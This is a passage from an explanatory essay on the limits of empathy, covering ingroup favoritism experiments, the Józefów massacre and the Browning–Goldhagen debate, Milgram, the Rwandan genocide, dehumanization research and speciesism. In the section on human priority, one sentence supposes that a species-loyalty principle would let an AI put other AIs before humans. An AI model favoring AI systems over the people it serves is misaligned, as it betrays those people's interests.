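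### Cooperation between groups

Experiments on cooperation have much larger samples, and they measure what people do with money instead of what they say they feel. In *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled 212 results from studies in which people could cooperate with insiders or outsiders. People cooperated more with insiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if group membership made no difference. The overlap is so large that nobody could reliably guess from a person's generosity which kind of partner they had.

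Some of this gap has a cause other than caring more about insiders. Balliet and colleagues found more favoritism when both partners knew that they belonged to the same group than when only one knew. If people simply cared more about insiders, it shouldn't matter whether the insider knew. The difference makes sense if people are hoping for cooperation in return, and that explanation fits the doubt that Everett and colleagues raised about money games.

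The pooled studies also suggest that people cooperate more with insiders because they favor them, not because they want to hurt outsiders. People treated strangers of unknown membership much like outsiders. In the Eagles and Rattlers experiment, however, participants sympathized with such strangers as they did with teammates. One likely reason the results differ is that competition gave participants a rival to dislike. Another is that sympathy for a stranger's wet clothes is free, whereas people have limited money to give and may save it for those they expect to return the favor.

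Favoritism of this kind seems to exist almost everywhere. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated more with partners from their own country than with foreigners, and to a similar degree across countries. They did so whether their choices were public or private, so a wish to look loyal can't be the main reason. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found much stronger favoritism in their 20-country study, but their participants had just competed against the other team.

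These experiments suggest that the empathy gap between groups is widespread but usually modest, and that competition can widen it considerably. The brain studies show that some of the gap begins before people have time to think, but they don't show that it is large or that people can't act against it.

A modest gap can do serious harm when people have to choose whom to help. Suppose a thousand officials each have one apartment and two equally needy applicants, one from their own group and one from another. If officials are on average 0.32 standard deviations more willing to help insiders, and each chooses the applicant they are more willing to help, about 590 apartments will go to insiders and 410 to outsiders. Few officials would need to feel any hostility, and most could honestly say they had felt sorry for both applicants.

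## How ordinary people came to take part in mass killing

A modest empathy gap could lead officials to favor their own group when they allocate housing, but it can't easily explain why people take part in mass killing. Those who do may feel nothing for their victims, or they may feel something and kill them anyway. Restoring empathy might stop people who feel nothing, but preventing killing by people who already feel some empathy depends more on what else could hold them back.

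### The massacre at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men that served in occupied Poland. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs its first massacre from testimony that 210 former members gave prosecutors in the 1960s and early 1970s. Most of the men were dockworkers, truck drivers, salesmen and the like from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, and all had grown up before it took power.

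On July 13, 1942, the men of Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived at dawn in the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that they had orders to send the young men to a labor camp and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said he disliked the orders, but reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men stepped forward.

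Others got out of the shooting later in the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, and a few loitered by the trucks, trying to look busy. In one company, each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to kill. Several men stopped after a few shots. One asked to be excused when he found that his second victim was a German mother from Kassel, there with her daughter. Another deliberately missed his fourth victim, ran into the woods and vomited. Most of the men kept shooting until evening, then returned to their barracks, ate almost nothing and drank heavily.

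Browning estimates that 80 to 90% of the battalion's men went on to kill, although almost all of them were horrified at first. He gives this estimate in the last chapter of his 1992 book about the battalion, a chapter The Montréal Review reprinted in 2024 as *Ordinary Men*.

Their distress doesn't prove that they shared their victims' fear. Some were reacting to the blood, and many talked about their own nerves rather than the people they had shot. But disgust at gore can't explain why most of them avoided shooting infants during the roundup, despite orders, yet shot people too sick to walk. Trapp is the closest example of a man who felt for the victims and had them killed anyway. Witnesses remembered him "weeping like a child" in the village that day and insisting that orders were orders.

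### How the killing became easier

After Józefów, the battalion took part in more shootings, but more often it forced Jews out of the ghettos and onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Auxiliaries whom the Germans had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps usually did the most brutal work. They drove people from their homes with whips and clubs and shot those who couldn't walk to the station. The policemen surrounded the ghettos, and the gassing happened where they couldn't see it. Decades later, the policemen still spoke of Józefów with horror, but they described the deportations calmly and said they had only been "in the police cordon."

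For small shootings, officers asked for volunteers or chose men they knew to be willing. Men who hated the work could usually stay away, so the firing squads came to consist of those who minded least. Alcohol also helped the men take part. A policeman who didn't drink said most of the others drank so much because such a life was intolerable sober.

There were also practical reasons to use the trains, since the shooting at Józefów had gone so slowly that officers feared it wouldn't be over by nightfall. But the men's reactions suggest that distance from the killing mattered to them, and it wouldn't have if they had felt nothing from the start.

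But some of the men didn't need distance to kill. The battalion also searched the forests for Jews who had escaped and shot them on the spot. Some policemen who had been horrified at Józefów later volunteered for these "Jew hunts." Few of the men had ever seen combat, so Browning concludes that they became brutal through killing rather than starting out that way.

### Browning and Goldhagen

Browning thinks the men shot their victims mainly out of conformity. A policeman who refused left more of the killing to his comrades and risked becoming an outcast in a small unit, far from home and among hostile people. Refusing also implied that he was morally better than the others. Most of those who refused avoided implying this by saying they were too weak to kill.

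Fear of punishment is a poor explanation for the killing. Browning reports that in 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant could document a single case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thinks that years of propaganda, together with the war, had made it easier for the men to see Jews as enemies to whom they owed nothing, but he does not think that the battalion's political lessons turned them into killers. In about 200 issues of the police's ideological circulars, he found only two articles devoted entirely to Jews. A pamphlet on race ended by urging its readers to have more children, although the reservists were middle-aged.

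The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 killed because they believed it was right. He and Christopher Browning debated this at a symposium published as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen held that a violent form of antisemitism had become normal in Germany long before Hitler, and that the state only had to activate it. He quoted a member of the battalion who said that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Another member recalled that photographs of the battalion's operations hung on a wall and that anyone could order copies.

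Goldhagen's best evidence comes from a march of prisoners out of the Helmbrechts camp near the end of the war. On the second day, one of Heinrich Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and treat them well. Over the three-week march, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women. Obedience can't explain killings that broke an order, and conformity alone can't explain why the guards killed only Jewish women.

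Browning answered that German units also massacred people whom Germans had not traditionally hated so intensely. In January 1943, some men from Battalion 101 were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, most of them women. They continued after learning that the policeman was only wounded, and then went to the cinema.

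The battalion also included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One German witness said they took part in every action. Two of them later wrote about the small ways they had resisted the Germans, but neither claimed to have refused to kill Jews. Browning takes this silence to mean that they behaved like everyone else. That is plausible, but it is a lot to infer from one witness and two memoirs that never mention Jews.

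His evidence from Mir, in Belorussia, is better because it doesn't depend on the killers' own accounts. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at the German police station there. Three of the thirteen policemen never joined in actions against Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them about it. At least one of the others was a sadist. But Rufeisen had the impression that the policemen considered killing Jews "dirty" and preferred not to discuss it, while they saw fighting partisans as ordinary soldiering.

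Both historians had to work with unreliable witnesses. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, fourteen members of the battalion stood trial in 1967. Under German law, racial hatred could help turn a killing into murder. Suspects therefore had reason not to mention it, and their interrogators rarely asked. Goldhagen therefore ignored any excuse that other evidence didn't confirm, but this rule excluded most of the testimony about reluctance, including the account of the man who had vomited in the woods. That man first told investigators that he remembered almost nothing, then returned uninvited two days later to describe the massacre because it was on his conscience.

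Browning better explains how the men of Battalion 101 began to kill, because he accounts for their distress as well as their obedience. Goldhagen is more convincing about the cruelty that went beyond orders. Antisemitism also did much to determine who the victims were. Browning accepts that it mattered but objects to treating it as the whole explanation.

### Authority and peers in Milgram's experiments

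In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the best-known versions, about two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the highest voltage. People often cite this result as proof that almost anyone will commit atrocities if an authority tells them to.

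Later work supports a narrower conclusion. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to the end. Participants were less likely to continue when they were closer to the victim, when the experimenter was farther away, or when other people in the room refused. Some also doubted that the shocks were real, and a reanalysis of Milgram's records by Perry and colleagues (2020) found that those who believed in the shocks were more likely to stop. Direct orders did not work well. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, no participant continued after hearing "You have no other choice, you must go on."

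The effects of distance and of other people's refusal in Milgram's experiments fit what happened at Józefów, where some men dropped out at close range but most stayed with their comrades. The comparison is weaker for authority, because Trapp was a reluctant commander who offered the men a way out, though he was passing on orders from much more powerful people. Milgram also promised his volunteers that the shocks would do no permanent damage, while the policemen knew they were killing people.

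### Neighbors in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least half a million people from the Tutsi minority. Many Rwandans killed people they had known for years, unlike the policemen of Battalion 101, who were strangers to most of their victims.

The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), he interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, who resembled other Hutu men in age, work and education. Most said they had got along with their Tutsi neighbors before the genocide. They usually said they had taken part because of pressure from other Hutus, or out of fear and anger after the president was assassinated during a civil war. Prisoners have an obvious reason to blame pressure, but gangs did fine, beat and sometimes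 kill Hutus who wouldn't join them.

Lee Ann Fujii's *Killing Neighbors* (2009), based on interviews in two rural communities, describes how relatives, friends and local leaders pressured men to join the killing groups. The men killed mostly when they were with their group, and some helped Tutsis they met while on their own. Omar McDoom mapped perpetrators' homes in one community and found that people were more likely to take part if they lived near or with others who did. Recruitment through neighbors and family would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if similar people tend to live near each other.

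A man who hides one Tutsi and helps to kill another can evidently care about a Tutsi, and he can't be acting consistently on a belief that all Tutsis have to die. Friendship may explain some of these rescues. But men acted differently alone than in company, which suggests that many of them cared about Tutsis but did not act on it in front of the group.

### Whether killers see their victims as human

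Another explanation is that killers stop seeing their victims as fully human, so that their normal feelings for other people no longer apply. The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), distinguishes two ways in which this can happen:

| | Animalistic dehumanization | Mechanistic dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities denied | Reason, self-control, refinement, moral sense | Emotion, warmth, individuality, a will of one's own |
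| Victims seem like | Animals | Machines or objects |
| Typical feeling toward them | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
| Typical setting | Ethnic conflict | Medicine and technology |

The deportations to Treblinka may have involved two kinds of dehumanization. Propaganda compared Jews to vermin, while the officials who scheduled the trains could treat them as freight.

Nour Kteily and colleagues developed a blunt measure of dehumanization in 2015. They showed people the familiar drawing of human evolution, from an apelike creature to a modern human, and asked them to place different groups on it using a slider from 0 to 100. Americans who placed Arabs lower than Americans were more willing to endorse discrimination against Arabs. But a low score may partly reflect disapproval. In *‘It’s not just immoral!’*, a 2025 study that used a similar scale, people rated wrongdoers as less evolved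 the more harmful or degrading their behavior was.

The psychologist Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, doubts that most persecutors see their victims as less than human. She argues that animal comparisons are weak evidence of dehumanisation because people also use them for their own side. Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Similarly, laboratory tests in which White Americans associate Black people with apes show that they link the two ideas, not that they think Black people are like apes.

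Over also points out that Nazi propaganda called Jews swindlers and deceivers in the same texts that called them parasites, although a parasite can't swindle anyone. Accusing people of malice or scheming treats them as having human minds. She thinks researchers miss this because the human qualities they list are mostly good ones, such as civility and warmth. If researchers had asked people how humans differ from angels, the answers might have included spite and greed.

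Over's last two objections concern the link with violence. Persecutors often attack people for supposed human faults, and they humiliate their victims or kill them as a warning to others, which would make no sense with rats. People also take good care of babies and pets without crediting them with every human quality. Over suggests that propagandists call people lice because the word implies at once that a group is dirty, dangerous and inferior.

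Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over attacks a straw man. They have a point, since much of the research is about subtler forms of dehumanization than denying that someone is human, such as believing that outsiders feel complex emotions like guilt or nostalgia less. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, observe that someone can believe this and still know that outsiders can feel humiliated. But their review also supports Over on an important point, because it reports that participants attributed unflattering emotions that people consider uniquely human more to outsiders than to their own group.

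Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for dehumanization in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. They counted how often passages about Jews used words for feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy," and words for thinking and planning. Words for feelings became rarer before the mass murder began in 1941, as expected if propagandists were weakening their readers' concern. After it began, words for thinking and planning became more common, which fits Over's picture of the cunning enemy. The evidence is patchy, because only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyze. It also comes from propagandists, who may not have thought like the men who did the shooting.

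Dehumanization may matter more for some kinds of violence than for others. In five experiments, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*) found that dehumanizing victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, but not for reasons they thought were moral. For example, people who thought sweatshop workers were less able to plan, love or feel pain were more willing to accept sweatshop labor. The FORRT database lists a successful replication from 2024.

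*Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, distinguishes violence for gain from violence for revenge. A robber who shoots someone for money doesn't want him to suffer, so it helps the robber not to think about what his victim feels. Someone who wants revenge does want the victim to suffer, which is possible only if the victim can think and feel.

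Moral anger and dehumanization can still occur together. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (2013), people who felt more outrage at criminals also dehumanized them more, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. This is consistent with Rai and colleagues' findings, because the anger may come first and the dehumanization may not increase the wish to punish.

Applied to the Holocaust, the distinction suggests that officials who never met their victims could ignore the victims' feelings, while guards who tormented prisoners out of hatred relied on the prisoners' ability to suffer. Many of the men at Józefów fit neither description, since they had little to gain and did not seem to want revenge. They apparently saw their victims as human enough that killing them was upsetting, and dehumanization may have helped them live with the killing afterward more than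 it led them to start.

### What held the refusers back

The men of Battalion 101 who refused to take part were not clearly more empathetic than the others. The best known is a reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Buchmann. The night before the massacre, he said he could not help shoot unarmed women and children, and asked for a different assignment. He later told Trapp he would join such actions only on a direct order. Trapp protected him, and Buchmann was promoted after returning to Hamburg.

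Buchmann explained his refusal by saying that he owned a prosperous business and didn't need a police career. He also said that trading abroad had given him a better view of things and that he already knew many Jews. Another man who refused said he had a trade to go back to. Buchmann may have emphasized money to avoid condemning his former colleagues, who were on trial at the time. But both men had a life outside the battalion, so its approval mattered less to them.

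Men who refused got extra guard duty and insults, and some officers said that a man who wouldn't shoot was "no man." It was easier to refuse in private. Only about a dozen men stepped forward in front of the whole battalion, but if Browning's estimate is right, 50 to 100 of the 500 avoided killing or stopped after they had started. Having the commander's permission also made it easier to refuse. Browning knows of no other commander who invited his men to refuse as openly as Trapp did, although Goldhagen says that men in at least nine police battalions had been told they did not have to kill. Even Buchmann gave in once, when Trapp was away and the local Security Police ordered him to take his men to a shooting.

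These refusals did little for the victims. A man who said he was too weak to shoot did not challenge the order, and his officers could replace him. Encouraging others to refuse was much riskier, and Browning notes that men who did so faced courts-martial for undermining morale. One policeman who turned down Trapp's offer said he had thought the Jews would not escape even if he did not take part. He was probably right, but every man in the battalion could have reasoned the same way.

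## Empathy and moral concern for animals

Propagandists compare people to animals because nearly everyone accepts treatment of animals that they would call an atrocity if the victims were human. People may accept it because they feel little for animals, because they have thought about it and decided that animals count for less, or because they care about animals but want meat more. What might change their behavior depends on the reason. Films of slaughterhouses might move people who have never felt anything for a chicken. Someone who believes humans matter far more than chickens would need an argument, while someone who already feels guilty about eating chickens might need only a cheap meat substitute.

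### The number of animals people use

Farmers and slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about eleven animals per person. The total grew by about 1.85% in a year, roughly twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The official count leaves out the male chicks that egg producers kill, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

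Governments report fish by weight, so researchers estimate the number of fish by dividing the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for farmed fish, and *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) covers wild-caught fish the same way. Mood's organization, Fishcount, has a similar estimate for farmed crustaceans such as shrimp.

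| Animals | Number per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Farmed fish | 124 billion (range 78 to 171 billion) | 2019 |
| Wild fish | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Average for 2000–2019 |
| Farmed crustaceans | 250 to 600 billion | 2017 |

Some of these researchers work for an animal welfare charity, but they publish their method, and even their lowest figure for farmed fish is close to the number of land animals.

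The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals live in factory farms, and that the share rises to 94% when farmed fish are included. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports these estimates but describes them as rough. The figure for land animals relies on another organization's poorly documented assumptions, and the figure for fish assumes that nearly all fish farms are intensive. The US estimate of 99% is based on better data, but it counts animals as factory-farmed if large operations confine them for at least 45 days a year, so it can include cattle that spend most of the year on pasture.

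People also go to great expense for animals. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens in 2012, and more than 2,000 food companies have pledged to stop using suppliers that cage hens or pigs, according to the campaign group Humane World for Animals. But the animals that people kill in the largest numbers have the least protection. The US humane slaughter law does not cover chickens. Mood and colleagues found that 70 to 72% of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter, and that less than 1% have legal protection written specifically for fish. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or die in icy slush without being stunned first.

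### Similarity and vulnerability

People may neglect fish partly because they can't tell what a fish feels. For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed about 3,500 people photographs of 52 species, two at a time. Some said which of the two had feelings they could better understand, and others said which they would save if both were about to die. Each person judged 22 pairs, and a species' score was the chance that people chose it over another species picked at random.

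The scores for understanding a species and for saving it both fell as species became more distantly related to humans. The score for understanding ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12, and it stopped falling among species whose ancestors split from humans' more than about 600 million years ago, such as lampreys, ticks and oak trees. Miralles and colleagues call this score "empathy," but it measures how well people think they could understand an animal, which is closer to perspective taking. The score for saving a species measures concern more directly, and the two scores were closely correlated (0.87).

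The researchers found a gradual decline in people's answers, not a sudden drop at a boundary such as the one between animals with and without backbones. A sudden drop might have suggested that people were applying a moral principle. The researchers think people were responding to visible signs of similarity, such as a face. There were exceptions. People were less willing to save the tick than its relatives, and more willing to save the oak than other plants. They also gave the great white shark a fairly high priority, so being dangerous doesn't always count against an animal.

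Similarity to humans can help explain why chickens and fish get less sympathy than mammals, but not why people keep dogs in their homes and pigs in crates, since dogs and pigs are equally distant relatives of humans. The huge numbers of chickens and fish killed for food don't necessarily show that people care least about them, because it takes hundreds of chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

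Vulnerability also matters, and it can outweigh species. In *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017) gave 256 American students a fictitious news report about a brutal beating. According to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, each student read about either a one-year-old child, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. The students reported more distress and concern for the child, the puppy and the grown dog than for the adult human. The researchers had predicted that age would matter because it affects how helpless a victim seems. The dog's age made no difference, perhaps because a dog of any age seems helpless against a person with a weapon.

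This result is good evidence that people can have strong feelings for other species. But none of the students had to choose between a man and a dog, and someone who feels worse about the dog might still save the man.

### Why people put humans first

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people favor humans because humans have more advanced minds or simply because they are human. In their first study, 250 Americans read about humans with mental impairments and chimpanzees. Some individuals of each species could use a little language, make simple plans and feel grief. Others could do none of these things. The researchers told participants that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same abilities, and that all could suffer equally. Participants then decided who should get the only dose of a lifesaving medicine.

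| Who needs the medicine | Human first | Either is equally right | Chimpanzee first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More able human, less able chimpanzee | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| More able human, more able chimpanzee | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Less able human, less able chimpanzee | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Less able human, more able chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Mental ability made some difference, but species mattered more. In case some participants didn't believe the claim about equal minds, the researchers excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' abilities lower than those of equally able humans. Including them did not change the pattern. In a second study, some chimpanzees had abilities at or above the normal human level. When the chimpanzee was more able than the human, 53.3% of participants still put the human first and 28.9% chose the chimpanzee.

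People also gave ability more weight when judging animals than when judging humans. In the first study, 48% of participants favored the more able patient when both were chimpanzees. When both were human, 32% did, and most of the rest thought it equally right to save either.

Caviola (2019) found that people value some species less than others even after researchers account for their beliefs about each species' intelligence and capacity to suffer. People who agreed more strongly with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" were less willing to help animals. They also tended to be more prejudiced against other groups of people, according to a summary in *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany*. The link with prejudice is consistent with the idea that speciesism and racism have a common source, but it doesn't show that the two are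 equally wrong.

People seem to put humans before animals even on reflection. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, report that people favored humans more when asked to deliberate than when asked to rely on their emotions. Their explanation is that people feel warmly toward animals, especially dogs, but on reflection rank humans above animals, and rank dogs, pigs, chimpanzees and elephants about equally. Reflection therefore seems to make people value dogs and pigs more equally, but favor humans over both more strongly. This counts somewhat against Singer's expectation that reasoning will widen the moral circle, though he has in mind argument over generations rather than a few minutes of deliberation in an experiment.

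### Children's choices

If people naturally put humans before animals, children should too. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues tested this in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021). They asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats and either choose one to save or say they couldn't decide.

| Choice | Children saving the human | Children saving the animal | Adults saving the human | Adults saving the animal |
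|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% | 28% | 85% | 8% |
| One human or one pig | 57% | 18% | 93% | 3% |

When one boat held one human and the other held 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the human. The researchers' claim that "almost all" adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs overstates the result for dogs.

The children might have chosen as they did because they liked dogs or preferred larger numbers. To rule out a liking for dogs, the researchers asked 61 other children what a man who always does the right thing would do, and got similar answers. The pattern also remained when they excluded children who picked the larger number even in cases such as ten plates against one person. Children's ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer were similar to adults' ratings, so the children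 did not think more highly of animals' minds.

Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn the strong adult preference for humans from their society, probably in adolescence. They found no significant change between the ages of 5 and 9, but they didn't test teenagers, so the timing is a guess. Familiarity with animals may also matter. In the main study, children who spent time with dogs leaned slightly toward saving dogs over humans, while other children leaned slightly toward saving humans. This difference was not statistically clear in the smaller follow-up.

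*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, tested whether children give less weight than adults to species itself or only to intelligence. Children and adults in the United States and Spain heard a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others less so. Even when a person and a monkey were equally clever, children favored the person less than adults did, so species itself seems to matter less to children.

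Other research suggests that concern for animals declines as children get older, even if moral circles widen over history. Caviola and colleagues cite studies in which five-year-olds placed more animals at the center of their moral circle than ten-year-olds did. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that British children aged 9 to 11 were more likely than adults to call farm animals pets instead of food, and thought eating animals was less acceptable. But children don't buy the family's food, and they sacrifice nothing when they choose to save dogs in a hypothetical dilemma. Their answers are good evidence that the adult ranking isn't fixed at birth, but weaker evidence that children would give up anything for an animal.

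### The meat paradox

Many people who eat meat say they care about animals and oppose hurting them. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. One way to resolve it is to believe that the animals people eat have too little of a mind to suffer much.

In 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues asked 71 Australian students about 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies. The more mental abilities the students attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it, with a correlation of −0.42 across the animals. That could mean that people play down the minds of animals they eat, or that they avoid eating animals they already consider intelligent.

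A second experiment, with 66 meat eaters, separated these possibilities. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb and read that one would move to another field to graze with its companions, while the other would go to a slaughterhouse and become supermarket meat. The researchers varied which animal had which fate. Participants then rated each animal's abilities, such as feeling pain, feeling joy and making plans. They attributed less mental capacity to the animal that would become food, although its fate was not evidence of its mental capacity.

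Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated both studies with 959 American meat eaters. The correlation was −0.45. The effect of an animal's fate was 0.30 standard deviations, which is a little smaller than the original 0.40 but unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large.

This result supports the view that self-interest competes with real concern, because someone who didn't care about cows would have no reason to underestimate what a cow can feel. But the experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. A description of an animal grazing with companions shows it doing something, while a description of meat products makes it sound like an object. That difference could change how people see an animal's mind even if they felt no guilt. The effect is also small, and most people who buy chicken probably aren't thinking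 about chickens' minds.

*The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* describes how meat marketing avoids references to live animals, and how packaged meat rarely comes with eyes, hair or a head. This makes it easy for shoppers not to think about the animals, and separating meat from animals in one's mind reduces both empathy for them and disgust at killing them. The "akrasia" in the title is the philosophical term for weakness of will, which can lead people to act against their own judgment even when they have no false beliefs to correct. A man may sincerely believe that he shouldn't buy factory-farmed bacon, know where it comes from, and even feel sorry for the pig, but buy it anyway because he likes it.

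### Singer's argument against speciesism

Singer made the best-known case against speciesism in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that the interests of every being that can suffer deserve equal consideration. This doesn't mean treating all species alike, because their interests differ in important ways. A pig, for example, has no interest in voting. *The Speciesism Debate* notes that critics sometimes overlook this. Singer can accept that death is usually worse for a person with long-term plans than for a dog, so he could save the human in many of the boat dilemmas. He objects to giving a pig's pain less weight than equal human pain simply because the sufferer is a pig.

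People who disagree with Singer often say that humans matter more because they can reason, talk or make moral choices. Singer answers that newborn babies can't do these things, and neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Almost nobody thinks it would be acceptable to farm them or perform painful experiments on them, yet they would have no special protection if it depended on these abilities. Singer concludes that they are protected because of their species, and that species is no better a reason than race for ignoring someone's pain.

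The medicine experiments support Singer's account of how people think. Most participants put the human first even when the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer just as much. The experiments on meat also support his case, because they suggest that people adjust their beliefs about animals to suit what they eat. But a psychological finding can't show whether people are right to put humans first. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* makes this distinction, even though it concludes that people probably favor humans simply for being human.

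### The defense of human priority

The philosopher Carl Cohen replied to Singer in 1986 that rights don't depend on an individual's abilities. In his view, every human has rights because humans are a kind of being that can make moral choices, even if some humans can't make such choices themselves. This view protects babies and people with disabilities, but it doesn't explain why an individual's treatment should depend on what others of its kind can do. It also doesn't seem to be most people's reason for favoring humans. When Caviola and colleagues described aliens whose species was typically at least as intelligent as humans, most participants still put humans first.

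Bernard Williams offered a defense that fits these judgments better. In his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*, he accepts that humans are not more important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He argues that people value things from within human life, where "she's a human being" is a good reason to help someone, much as "she's my sister" is. Williams thinks racism is different because racists usually feel a need to back it up with claims about intelligence or character, and those claims are false.

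Many participants in *Humans first* seemed to think along these lines. They judged that members of any species should put their own kind first, which would presumably let an AI put other AIs before humans. Some also thought humans were more valuable regardless of who was choosing, a view that Williams's argument doesn't support. Defenders of human priority can add that people favor humans more when they deliberate, and that children may favor humans less because they don't yet understand how much a person's death affects others. Singer's best reply is that people have often thought "he's one of us" was reason enough to favor their own tribe or nation, without any theory about outsiders' intelligence, so a loyalty can feel natural without being fair.

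Even if Williams is right, people treat animals far worse than loyalty justifies. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before the neighbor's, but he may not lock the neighbor's daughter in a crate to get cheaper groceries. A defense of factory farming would have to show that animals' suffering matters so little that cheaper meat outweighs it. Few people seem to value dogs that little, since 39% of the adults in the boat study did not choose one human over 100 dogs.

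Many adults therefore do seem to believe that humans rank above animals, but that belief can't by itself explain why they accept factory farms. Lack of feeling for the animals explains more in the case of fish, whose emotions people find hard to imagine. For pigs and hens, the better explanation is that people care somewhat but not enough to pay more or change their habits. In 2018, when most American hens lived in cages, about 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens and meat from tightly confined pigs and calves. Many of those voters must have been buying such eggs. A shopper who pays extra for better eggs makes almost no difference to how farmers keep hens, whereas a voter can help impose the higher price on everyone.

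## Whether contact and interdependence extend empathy

In the boat study, children who spent time with dogs leaned slightly toward saving them. Many people hope that time together will similarly lead neighbors and workmates of different religions to care about each other. People who meet this way often become friends. But a Christian in a large city can befriend only a handful of its Muslims, so the value of contact depends largely on whether his concern extends to the Muslims he never meets.

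Researchers in this field usually measure prejudice, meaning hostile beliefs and feelings about a group, or behavior. Few measure empathy itself, so much of the evidence about it is indirect.

### The contact hypothesis

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under the right conditions. He did not think contact was enough by itself, and seeing their slaves every day did not rid slaveholders of prejudice. He argued that contact works best when the groups have equal status in the situation where they meet, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. A mixed crew of firefighters of the same rank would meet all four conditions, while a rich family and its foreign maid might have only the support of authorities, law or custom.

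Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, pooled studies of three ways contact might reduce prejudice. It could teach people about the outgroup, make them less anxious about meeting its members, or increase their empathy and perspective taking. They found some support for all three, but the least for knowledge.

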